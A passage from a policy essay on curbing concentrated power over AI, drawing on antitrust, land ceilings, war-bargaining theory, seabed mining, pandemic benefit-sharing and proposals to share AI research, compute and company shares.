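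Other companies built more on Bell's patents. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, estimates the increase at 17 per cent and attributes it mainly to young and small companies. The increase lasted, but it occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still ran the telephone network and made its own equipment, so a newcomer that used Bell's patents to design a better telephone exchange would have had almost nobody to sell it to.

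This is good evidence that a dominant company's patents can hold back inventors elsewhere, but weaker evidence about forced sharing in general, because Bell had already made the inventions when the decree came and its telephone monopoly still paid for the laboratory. The ban on entering other industries may also have encouraged small companies in those industries, which no longer had to fear competition from Bell.

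A similar order for AI might require a leading developer to license its existing models. If the Bell case is a guide, makers of medical software or robots would benefit more than rival developers, who would still need chips and customers that the leader might control.

### Land ceilings in Rome and India

According to Roman tradition, a law of 367 BC limited each citizen to 500 iugera (about 125 hectares) of public land. The historian Livy reports that Licinius Stolo, who had proposed the law, later paid a fine for breaking it. He held 1,000 iugera together with his son, whom he had legally released from his authority so that the son could count as a separate owner.

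Tiberius Gracchus, an elected tribune, revived the long-unenforced limit in 133 BC. Holders could keep 500 iugera, plus 250 for each son, and a commission of three would give the rest to poor citizens. A group of senators and their followers killed him that year. The commission still distributed land, and his brother Gaius continued the reforms until he died in similar violence in 121 BC. Within about ten years, new laws ended the distribution and turned most of the remaining holdings into private property.

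India's states passed land ceilings in the decades after independence in 1947. Many of the early laws set the limit per person, so a landowner with a large family could keep several times the ceiling. Legislatures debated the laws for years, which gave owners time to transfer land to relatives, servants or invented people. In 1972 the central government recommended lower ceilings of 10 to 18 acres of the best irrigated land for a family of five. Plantations and some other holdings remained exempt. The states redistributed less than 2 per cent of the country's farmland under these laws.

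In a study published in 2000, the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess counted the land reform laws of each type that India's 16 main states had passed between 1958 and 1992. They looked at whether rural poverty fell faster after a state passed each type of law than it did in other states. Poverty fell after laws that gave tenants more secure rights or abolished the rent-collecting intermediaries between farmers and the state. Land ceilings had no clear effect.

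The study shows that passing a ceiling did little for the poor, but it can't show what a well-enforced one would have done, because Indian states hardly enforced theirs. Landowners sat in the legislatures that wrote the ceilings. Japan's land reform after 1945 came closer to testing an enforced limit. Under an American occupation that landlords could not vote out, the government bought most rented land and sold it cheaply to the tenants, and the share of farmland under tenancy fell from almost half to about a tenth.

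A weak ceiling can still do damage. In 2007 Maitreesh Ghatak and Sanchari Roy found that Indian land reform laws as a whole were associated with lower farm productivity, mainly because of the ceilings. When a law is easy to evade, owners may split up their farms on paper or avoid investing in land they might lose, while the poor receive very little.

Tenancy laws, by contrast, changed what landowners could do to their tenants without changing who owned the land. The closest equivalent for compute would be a rule that a cloud company can't cut off a developer at will or charge it more than other developers. Such a rule would be easier to enforce than a ceiling, but it wouldn't reduce the number of chips the company holds.

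### What ten frontier developers would cost

The strongest economic objection to a share limit in AI is the loss of economies of scale, the savings from doing something once for many customers. Suppose a frontier model costs $5 billion to develop. Ten independent developers would spend $50 billion on ten similar models, although one model could serve everyone. If a billion people use AI, the average development cost per user is $5 with one developer and $50 with ten.

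If developing a model costs F, answering a request costs c, and customers make Q requests, then n developers spend nF + cQ in total. The running cost, cQ, doesn't depend on the number of developers, but the development cost, nF, rises with each one. A limit on each developer's share of the market sets the minimum n.

| Largest share one developer may serve | Fewest developers needed | Total development cost | Extra cost compared with one developer |
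|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | $5 billion | none |
| One half | 2 | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| One third | 3 | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| One quarter | 4 | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| One tenth | 10 | $50 billion | $45 billion |

The example with ten developers is therefore a much stronger argument against a limit of one tenth than against a limit of one third. At least five companies were already paying to develop frontier models at the end of 2025. A one-third limit would not have added to their costs, and would only have prevented them from saving money by merging into fewer than three companies.

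Limiting each developer to a quarter of the world's chips would also reduce the size of the largest model any one developer could train. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, a developer with a quarter of it will have as much compute as today's whole stock in about 17 months. By this rough measure, the limit delays the largest possible model by the same 17 months, which people who want AI to slow down would count as a benefit.

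Competition also has benefits, starting with lower prices. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI from four developers. If a merger to three raised prices by 16.3 per cent, as in the estimate for mobile phones, customers who bought the same amount would pay $16.3 billion more a year. The merged company would save $5 billion each time it developed one model instead of two. If developers replaced their models once a year, the extra cost to customers would be more than three times the company's savings.

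In terms of efficiency, most of the $16.3 billion isn't wasted, because the developers' owners receive it. The only waste is the value of the AI that customers stop using when the price rises. But the case for a limit is about power. If the aim is to stop one company from becoming far more powerful than the rest, a large yearly payment to it from everyone else is a harm. The mobile estimate also may not apply to AI, since developers can copy one another's methods much more easily than phone companies can get spectrum.

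Ten developers may also find something that one would miss. If each has a 30 per cent chance of discovering an important new method, and the chances are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. But the chances are not independent if everyone tries the same thing. Corrigan complains that the leading American companies have all been building ever larger language models for years, and warns of a "digital monoculture" in which similar systems share the same weaknesses. More companies would help only if some of them took a different approach.

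A monopolist may hide useful inventions. According to Corrigan, AT&T invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but kept them off the market, fearing they would harm its business. Yet its monopoly profits also paid for research that had no immediate use. Corrigan cites a well-known finding that innovation rises with competition up to a point, then falls because profits get thin and rivals copy every advance. Nobody knows how much competition would maximize innovation in AI, but the finding does not support having a single dominant developer.

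### Incentives and investment abroad

Forced licensing can remove the reason to develop a model. Suppose a project costs $5 billion and has an even chance of success. If the developer can keep the model to itself, success earns it $15 billion. The project then brings in $7.5 billion on average, which is more than it costs, so the developer goes ahead. If the developer has to share the model with rivals for free, success might earn it only $6 billion. The project then brings in $3 billion on average, so nobody starts it. The developer needs at least $10 billion from a success to break even, so its rivals would have to pay it at least $4 billion in royalties.

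The Bell decree avoided most of this problem by making only existing patents free. A government could do the same once with AI models, but if developers expected it to do so every year, they would assume they were going to lose their next model too.

A share limit affects incentives differently, because a company at the limit gains nothing from making its product better than its rivals' if it can't serve the extra customers. Suppose half of all customers prefer one developer, but it may serve only a third. One customer in six then has to use a second choice, and the developer can raise its prices without losing sales. FSOC expected a mild version of this among banks close to the limit, which might compete less hard for some business.

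The limit also gives the leader a reason to help other companies grow, since its own ceiling rises with their holdings. The leader might lend smaller companies money to buy chips, which would spread compute more widely if those companies were really independent. If they weren't, the leader would be using them to evade the limit, as Licinius Stolo used his son to evade the limit on land.

Investment can also move abroad, and this risk is greater for AI than for any of the earlier cases. Land and radio spectrum cannot move, and most savers want a bank nearby, but an AI developer can build its next data centre in another country and serve the same customers from there. If a government counts only the chips inside its borders, it will push new data centres abroad. If it counts domestic companies' chips worldwide but not foreign companies' chips, it will handicap its own companies, much as the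 2010 limit handicaps American banks.

A government could reduce both problems by counting the worldwide holdings of every company that sells AI in its market. A company that wanted to grow past the limit would then have to give up its customers there. The United States or the European Union could credibly make that threat, but a small country that tried would probably lose the service. A limit on compute therefore has to come from a government with a very large market or from several governments acting together.

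### Regulating AI like a railway

Some lawyers agree that AI favours large companies and conclude that governments should regulate it more. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, argues that machine learning has the features of a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two. That is always true in the $5 billion example. The article divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate the first three. Applications look competitive, but most of them depend on those three layers.

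Open models don't solve this problem, according to the article, because whoever uses them still needs chips and a cloud. Ordinary antitrust law doesn't solve it either, because the government usually sues after the harm is done and argues one case at a time. The first Bell case took seven years. In that time, a company that doubled its compute every year relative to everyone else's would go from 5 per cent of the world's total to about 87 per cent.

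*Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by Sitaraman and Narechania, recommends rules that apply from the start. Structural separation would bar a cloud company from also developing models, so that it could not favour its own models over those of its customers. Equal access rules would let it do both but require it to serve everyone on the same terms. Interoperability rules would make it easier to move work from one cloud to another. It is much easier for a regulator to see whether a company is in a forbidden line of business than to prove that it secretly favours itself.

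They also accept that duplication can be wasteful. American railway companies built competing lines at great expense, cut prices until many went bankrupt, and then merged. To prevent similar waste in AI, a government might limit how many companies may enter. That is close to the opposite of a share limit, since it would protect a few large companies and then control how they behave.

Chilson (2025) rejected the diagnosis in his testimony to Congress, *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*. He agreed that models have large returns to scale, but said that chips and data centres have smaller returns because each one costs money to build. He pointed out that in 2024 alone, 11 developers produced models as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. He also argued that regulation usually protects established companies, because they can afford lawyers that small companies can't.

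His evidence is a good reason to doubt that models are already a natural monopoly. It is less informative about the cost of staying at the frontier, which has kept rising, or about who owns the chips. The point about lawyers is a strong objection to licensing rules that every company must follow, but a weaker one to a share limit, which small companies would never come near. They might still have to report their holdings so that a regulator could calculate the total.

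Utility rules and share limits also address different dangers. An electricity company that must charge everyone the same price can't do much harm with its monopoly, because it can't command or fight people with electricity alone. A cloud company that treated all its customers equally could still own most of the world's AI chips, and could use them for itself if it stopped obeying the rules. Structural separation would help by keeping the largest stock of chips apart from the best models, but it would not shrink that stock.

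Sitaraman and Narechania also propose a public option, a government cloud that would compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would give small developers another provider and could hold prices down. Unlike a public stake in an AI company, it would also give direct control of chips to the government, which already commands the army and the police.

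## Rules that make strong states give to weaker ones

A transfer rule between states has to leave the strong state better off than it would be if it refused, even after the weaker states have grown stronger. Nobody can order a powerful state to comply the way a court can order a company to open its patents, because the court's order works only if the state can punish a company that refuses.

### Why a declining state attacks

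War destroys things, so there is always some peaceful division that would leave both sides better off than fighting. In 1995 Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem: a state that will soon be stronger can't bind itself to today's bargain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power it takes to cause a war in this way. (This is the Powell who modelled bargaining over territory.)

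Suppose two states share a territory that yields 100 units of income a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of that, leaving the winner 80 a year. One state is declining, with a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today but only a 30 per cent chance from next year on. Both states look ten years ahead.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 70 per cent of 80, or 56 a year and 560 over ten years. The rising state can expect 24 a year. Both would do better with a lasting agreement that gave 60 a year to the declining state and 40 to the rising one. But from next year the rising state could expect 56 a year by fighting, so it would insist on at least 56 and leave its rival at most 44. Even if the rising state handed over all 100 units in the first year, the declining state would get no more than 496 over ten years. That is less than the 560 it can expect from war, so it attacks.

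Neither state in this example is mistaken about the other or eager for war. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the terms of peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it also fears a later attack.

Under Powell's general rule, sufficiently patient states will fight if the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by what would remain after a war, is greater than what the war would destroy. In the example, a shift of 40 percentage points multiplied by the remaining 80 gives 32, which is more than the 20 destroyed. A shift of 20 points would give only 16, so the two states could reach a bargain. If a war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift is large enough to meet the condition. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk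 of a pre-emptive war. By Powell's rule, that risk depends on how suddenly AI would change the odds and how destructive the war would be, so it should be lower between states with secure nuclear weapons.

The rising state can sometimes avoid the attack by giving away part of its new strength. If it gives up enough weapons or factories to cut its chance of winning next year from 70 per cent to 50, it can then insist on no more than 40 units a year. In Powell's version of the game the declining state makes the offers, so it would keep the other 60, more than the 56 it could expect from attacking. The rising state would get 40 a year instead of 24. Fearon thinks this explains the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. This result is also the best theoretical argument for a transfer rule, because the strong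 state gives something up out of self-interest.

### Payments that prevent war and payments that cause it

*Peace agreements without commitment* (Beviá and Corchón, 2009) shows that a payment can keep the peace even when nobody can enforce a promise. The payment gives the recipient more to lose and leaves the payer with less worth taking.

In one version of their model, each state's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on the war, nobody recovers that money, and the winner takes everything else. Suppose a rich state has 90 units and a poor one has 10. If they fight, the poor state does best to spend all 10 and the rich state about 22. The poor state then has a 32 per cent chance of winning about 68 units, which is worth 21.6 units on average. That is more than twice what it has, so it attacks, and the rich state ends up with an average of 46.8. If the rich state instead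 gives the poor one 15 units, leaving them with 75 and 25, the poor state no longer gains by attacking, and both have more than they could expect to have after a war.

Payments fail when the gap in wealth is too wide. If the rich state has 99 units and the poor one has 1, the rich state would have to give up 24 units to keep the peace, leaving it with 75. It can expect 81 from war, so it prefers to fight. Payments can also fail when war costs very little, because the recipient would spend whatever it received on more arms. If every level of inequality and every cost of war were equally likely, war would occur in about 39 per cent of cases without payments and 5 per cent with them. These percentages describe only the model, because the conditions behind real wars aren't distributed this way. A later paper, *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo*, also finds that transfers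 without binding promises can improve the prospects for peace, but only under some conditions.

Many states have paid off an attacker, with mixed results. Beviá and Corchón mention the 5,000 pounds of gold and 30,000 pounds of silver that Rome gave the Gothic leader Alaric to lift a siege, but he sacked the city in 410 anyway. The Byzantine and Persian empires kept some of the truces they paid for, but their "everlasting" peace lasted ten years.

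The usual objection to such payments is that they strengthen the recipient, which then demands more. Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* (2007) gives an example of this. Two countries each have 100 units of wealth and an equal chance of winning a war. War costs each of them a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes a tenth of the loser's. One country's leader gets a share of any gains four times as large as their share of any losses. The table shows that leader's expected gains and losses from attacking after receiving different payments.

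| Payment received | Chance of winning | Leader's expected gain | Leader's expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20 | 15 | War |
| 8 units | just over 50% | about 18 | about 20 | Peace |
| 10 units | 75% | 27 | 17.5 | War |

The payment of 8 hardly changes the military balance, but the last two units change it sharply. The jump to 75 per cent is an assumption. Jackson and Morelli find that payments always work if neither leader has such a bias and the recipient can commit to keeping the peace.

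The same fear contributed to the Winter War of 1939. Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

Later work by Fearon, which Powell describes, partly answers the objection. If each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, the weaker side keeps giving ground and the two never fight. War comes when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Small concessions therefore avoid war, but they don't prevent further demands, and the side that concedes may go on conceding for years. This also suggests that strong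 states should hand over military strength in small pieces, which they can do with chips but not with a trained AI model, because a model is useful only as a whole.

Payments can also reward aggression. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a country gets 10 units from its neighbour without fighting if its leader is keener on war than its citizens are, so the citizens gain by choosing such a leader. If both countries choose such leaders, they go to war. A rule that sets each country's payment by a formula, regardless of any threats the country makes, would remove much of this incentive.

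### A second mine site for the rest of the world

The most ambitious transfer rule that states have written concerns the deep seabed. Parts of it are covered with potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national borders the common heritage of mankind. Only companies from a few industrial countries could hope to collect the nodules in the 1970s, but developing countries wanted a share of the proceeds.

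The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 set up an International Seabed Authority to license seabed mining and a mining company called the Enterprise that the Authority would own. An applicant had to survey an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and give the Authority its data on both. The Authority then chose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the applicant could mine the other.

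This works like sharing a cake between two children, where one cuts and the other chooses. If an applicant divided an area worth 200 into parts worth 120 and 80, the Authority could take the better part and leave the applicant with 80. An equal division guaranteed the applicant 100. The Authority didn't need to know in advance what the seabed was worth, and the applicant paid for the survey of both sites.

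Other clauses were more demanding. For up to ten years after the Enterprise started commercial production, the Authority could require miners to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it couldn't buy an equivalent on the open market. Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine through interest-free loans and loan guarantees. A ceiling tied to growth in world nickel demand would limit seabed production for up to 25 years, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

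The convention also limited each state's share of the seabed through an anti-monopoly clause that France had pressed for. The Authority had to refuse a new site to a state that already held, or sponsored companies that held, 2 per cent of the seabed open to ordinary applicants. To keep a state from taking most of the best district, the clause also barred it from taking more than 30 per cent of a 400,000-square-kilometre circle around the new site.

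### What the United States refused

In January 1982 Ronald Reagan said the United States would accept most of the convention but not its rules on seabed mining. He objected to the compulsory sale of private technology, to limits on production, and to voting rules that gave his country too little influence over the Authority. He also objected that three quarters of the members could later amend the mining rules and bind the rest. In April the conference adopted the text by 130 votes to 4. The United States voted against it, and 17 countries abstained. In July Reagan announced he would not sign.

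The convention was meant to be a package in which naval powers got the right to sail through straits and other countries' coastal waters, and developing countries got a share of the seabed. But in 1983 Reagan declared that the United States would follow the navigation rules as established custom, and other countries largely treated it as entitled to the rights in those rules. The United States thus received most of what the package offered it without agreeing to share the seabed.

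Most other industrial countries also stayed out, and without them the Authority would have had no money and no one to do the mining. In July 1994 the UN adopted a second agreement, which rewrote the mining rules before the convention came into force that November.

| Rule in the 1982 convention | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|
| Applicant surrenders one of two sites | Kept |
| Limit on one state's share of the seabed | Kept |
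| Compulsory sale of technology | Removed; the Enterprise must buy on the market or form joint ventures |
| Ceiling on production | Removed |
| States finance the Enterprise's first mine | Removed |
| Three quarters of members can impose new mining rules | Removed |

The agreement also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined, and let groups of states with common interests block decisions. President Clinton signed it, but the Senate never voted on the convention. Most other industrial countries joined.

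The clauses that survived were a relatively small burden on miners. A company that gave up half of a surveyed area still had a whole mine, and in 1994 nobody expected to open one soon. The removed clauses would have given a company's methods to a competitor or stopped the company from producing. Low metal prices in the 1980s had also lowered the stakes of the dispute for everyone, so the change in position may owe as much to the market as to the new terms.

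The countries that the reserved sites were meant for have not kept full control of them. Subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian business, hold exploration contracts for reserved sites under the sponsorship of Nauru and Tonga. Those countries receive fees and may one day receive royalties, but the company controls the work. The anti-monopoly clause doesn't prevent this, because it counts sites by sponsoring state and excludes reserved ones.

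On 24 April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within a week. The United States argues it is free to do this because it never joined the convention. The Authority and China objected that no country may license such mining on its own. An applicant under the American law does not have to surrender a second site, so a company with access to both systems can choose the one that demands less. Nobody had yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so the two-site rule had lasted three decades without having to produce any income.

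### Vaccines in exchange for viruses

Countries have been more willing to promise vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the laboratories of the World Health Organization (WHO). Foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia expected it could not afford. Its refusal worked as a threat because vaccine makers need recent samples, and rich countries needed to know how the virus was changing.

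The WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share flu viruses with the WHO's network of laboratories. A vaccine maker that wants the viruses signs a contract and chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it produces the doses, reserve at least 10 per cent at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs, and their share was originally $28 million a year. More than a dozen manufacturers have signed, but there has been no flu pandemic since, so nobody knows whether they would keep their commitments.

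The framework didn't cover Covid-19, which isn't influenza, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccine. In response, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025. During a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would make available to the WHO a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, medicines and tests as they are made. At least 10 per cent of production would be donated, and the rest of the WHO's share would be for sale at affordable prices. A company that made 500 million doses would set aside about 100 million and donate at least 50 million of them.

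None of this binds anyone yet. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have finished an annex on how they will share pathogens and the benefits, and 60 of them must then ratify it. They missed the deadline of May 2026 and gave themselves another year, as Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports. (PABS stands for pathogen access and benefit-sharing.)

The main dispute is about when a recipient's obligations begin. More than 80 states, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable obligations from the start. The European Union and other industrial countries replied that strict terms for every researcher would slow science, burden small companies and tempt people to bypass the system. In July the African countries proposed a network in which each country keeps control of its samples and raw data. The EU proposed common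 rules for existing laboratories and databases. Both plans include binding contracts and a permanent label for each sample, so that others can trace its origin and recipients.

The EU negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that the quarrel over access could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). A few days later, nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the September round stressed the need for contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). That round ended without consensus, though *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the two sides as moving closer. They were still discussing whether to leave influenza out of the annex. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador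 spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*). The target is May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

James Love, of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, thinks the WHO has little leverage to enforce the exchange. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he points out that a company refused a sample by the WHO can often get the pathogen elsewhere, and that it may be impossible to prove which genetic sequence a company used. He would enforce the obligation when a manufacturer seeks approval to sell its product, a step that governments control and companies cannot avoid.

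Love's proposal would bind manufacturers but not the governments of the countries where they operate. In 2021 India halted most exports of Covid-19 vaccine during a severe wave of infections, although its largest manufacturer had contracts to supply poorer countries. A percentage set aside for the WHO would likewise leave the producing country only if that country's government allowed it.

### Why vaccines were easier to share than mining technology

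An exchange gives a strong state a reason to give something up only if it can't get what it wants some other way. Manufacturers accepted the flu framework because they got viruses and the work of a laboratory network in return. The seabed bargain offered navigation rights in return for accepting the mining rules, but the United States could have those rights anyway. If Love is right, vaccine makers may also be able to get pathogens without accepting obligations in return.

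Fixing the percentages before countries knew who would gain also helped. Suppose five countries are equally likely to develop the next vaccine, and the one that does must give 20 of its first 100 doses to the others, 5 to each. Before the pandemic, each country has a one in five chance of giving up 20 doses and a four in five chance of receiving 5. On average it loses nothing, and it is insured against having no vaccine. A country that believes its chance of success is three in five expects to lose 10 doses on average, so it is much less likely to sign. With seabed mining, everyone knew by 1982 which countries had the companies that could do it, so the American government could see that it would be paying.

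Vaccines can't be used against the country that gives them away, and they may protect it by slowing the spread of the disease. The equipment that deep-sea miners would have had to sell was riskier to share. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine with a ship whose cover story was deep-sea mining, and the miners' equipment could have had similar uses.

Money and medical supplies should therefore be easiest for a strong state to give up, and weapons hardest. AI chips fall somewhere between because they have both civilian and military uses. A state that knows it is ahead in chips is also in the same position as the United States in 1982. It would have been easier to agree on a percentage before anyone knew who would lead.

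## Transfers from AI developers to rivals and the public

A government can't easily make a stronger state give anything up, but it can compel companies inside its own borders. Different proposals would have AI developers hand over research, computing power, shares or income. Some of these transfers would make a developer less able to impose its will on others, while the rest would make the public richer without reducing that ability.

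*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals by how much control they would give citizens over capital once AI and robots can do nearly all human work. Cash payments give the least. A state fund that owns shares gives somewhat more, and shares that citizens own themselves usually give more still. Citizens would have the most control if each owned some machinery and a switch to turn it off. Workers on strike have power because they can stop production, and the switch would give similar power to people whose labour nobody needs any longer.

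### Publishing the research

Plan A would require developers to publish almost everything they learn about building AI, so that dozens of companies could catch up. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, divides data centres into two types. One type would only run approved models for customers, whose conversations could stay private. The other would host all training and experiments, and anyone could rent chips there and get the same access as the developers' own researchers. The main things kept secret would be some of the training data and the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

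The research centres would send out only about one megabyte of data a second, to prevent anyone from smuggling out the weights. Users would bid for this capacity in a continuous auction, and a free public database would keep a copy of everything sent. Sending out a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days, even using the whole connection.

The supplement's "very rough" estimate is that about 67 per cent of progress in methods would leak under this system. Some of the progress that would not leak consists of improvements to large datasets. If researchers and auditors worked inside a security boundary and released only edited reports, about 47 per cent would still leak, because people would carry ideas out in their heads. Forbidding them to leave or communicate would cut this to about 14 per cent.

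A developer that publishes its methods gives up some power, but it keeps the advantage of its chips. A developer with half of the world's chips and methods four times as efficient as everyone else's has 80 per cent of effective compute. If publication removed its whole advantage in methods, its share would fall to 50 per cent, but no lower, because it would still have half the chips. If publication removed two thirds of the advantage, measured in doublings, the developer would still be about 1.6 times as efficient and have 61 per cent. A rival with a fifth as many chips would need about five times as long to train the same model using the published methods.

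Plan A's rule goes further than the order that opened AT&T's patents because it would also make future discoveries free to use. Economists would usually object that this removes the reason to invent, but the supplement counts it as a benefit, since companies would have less reason to race. For example, many researchers want AI systems to keep reasoning in text that people can read, but each company is tempted to try less readable methods that might work better, for fear that a competitor will do so first. If every company could see and copy the results, none would gain much by trying.

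A commenter on the plan's announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, thinks this overstates the effect, because a company can still profit from being first. Another points out that governments could not reverse the policy, since nobody can unpublish a method. The supplement predicts opposition from leading AI companies and much of the American executive branch.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that governments will probably have to settle for outside auditors instead of full publication. The paper argues that full publication would wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property and cost the United States much of its lead over China. Auditors could look for hidden loyalties in a model, but they would have to keep its methods secret. This would keep some of the oversight that publication allows but little of the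 help to rivals.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a broader case for mandatory diffusion in December 2025. He pointed to rules that already spread technology, such as bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggested taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax on companies that share their technology. Such a tax is gentler than compulsory publication, but the company with the most valuable secret could afford to pay it and keep the secret. If secrecy is worth $15 billion a year to a developer and the tax is $10 billion, the developer will pay the tax, which gives the public revenue but doesn't spread the technology.

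### Sharing computing power

Governments can give researchers access to chips by building public computing facilities. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites the National AI Research Resource in the United States and Europe's EuroHPC, which both pool publicly funded computing power for broad access. The research collaboration BigScience used a public grant of supercomputer time to produce an openly licensed language model.

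These facilities are small compared with a frontier developer's. The task force that designed the American one asked in 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years. At $2 an hour for each H100, that would keep about 25,000 H100s running for those six years, with nothing left for staff. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine that opened in Germany that year, has about 24,000 chips of the H100's generation. Barnett's study of past innovations suggests that this much computing power is plenty for discovering new methods, but it is far too little to compete with the largest companies in running AI.

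Chips are also harder to share than knowledge, because one person's computing job uses chip time that another person could have had. Garrido-Merchán draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, some for centuries. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and ways for users to change the rules. A public computing facility lacks that last feature if a ministry makes all the decisions, and its chips then add more to the government's power than to the public's.

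Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a slice of a future model's computing power to use, sell or donate, an idea known as universal basic compute. If the world's eight billion people had equally shared the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, each person would have had one H100 for less than four minutes a day, worth about 12 cents. The slices would grow with the world's stock of chips. But people who sold theirs would get only a small income, and a rich company could buy up the slices, as company A bought up permits in the earlier auction example. People who kept theirs would still depend on whoever ran the data centre.

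In an August 2026 manifesto, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for distributing AI widely. He wants to "give every person the ability to direct" superintelligence instead of centralising it (quoted in Goodman, 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*). He fears that an imbalance between individuals and government could end in a totalitarian state. He accepts that compute will always be scarce and proposes that companies build more of it and commit "the significant majority" to people's own goals.

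The argument has some force, because a government would find it harder to deceive or control citizens who each had a capable assistant that acted in their interests. Goodman answers that the companies would still own the compute and decide how to divide it. If a company split 70 per cent of its compute equally among a billion users and kept the other 30 per cent, it would control more than 400 million times as much compute as any one user. It could also change the division at any time.

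Goodman writes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's figure of 71 per cent also includes Meta, but ownership is still nearly as concentrated as Goodman says. Goodman would treat large owners of compute somewhat like telephone networks. The owners would keep their chips but have to follow equal access rules similar to those that Sitaraman and Narechania propose.

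### Shares in the developers

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to transfer half of the stock of the largest American AI companies to the public through a one-time tax paid in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

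A seven-member commission would manage the shares and vote them to block decisions that harm the public. The president would choose its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. At June 2026 share prices, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent a year would give about 340 million people just over $1,000 each.

Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would not have paid for its shares, so it would not lose any money it had put in. But the fund's shares would still fall in value as much as anyone else's. If share prices halved, the fund would be worth $3.5 trillion and the yearly payment would fall to about $500.

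Sanders chose to tax stock because he considers it far more valuable than profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. A company that loses money owes nothing under a tax on profits, but could still hand over shares. Such a company usually pays no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay citizens. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent after ten years, reducing the public's control over the company.

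Owning half of the shares may also bring much less than half of the votes. Suppose a founder holds 20 of a company's 100 shares, and each of the founder's shares has ten votes while every other share has one. The company then issues 100 new one-vote shares to the fund. The fund now owns half of the company but has only 26 per cent of the votes, while the founder keeps a majority, with 53 per cent. The public would have real control only if the law gave the fund's shares extra votes or removed the extra votes from the founder's shares.

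If the fund did get control, it would control competing companies at the same time. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so under a share limit that counts affiliates together, the fund could become the world's largest holder of them. The president, who already commands the army, would nominate the members of the commission that runs the fund. Staggered terms and the bipartisan list might help, but a president with a loyal Congress could still fill the commission with allies.

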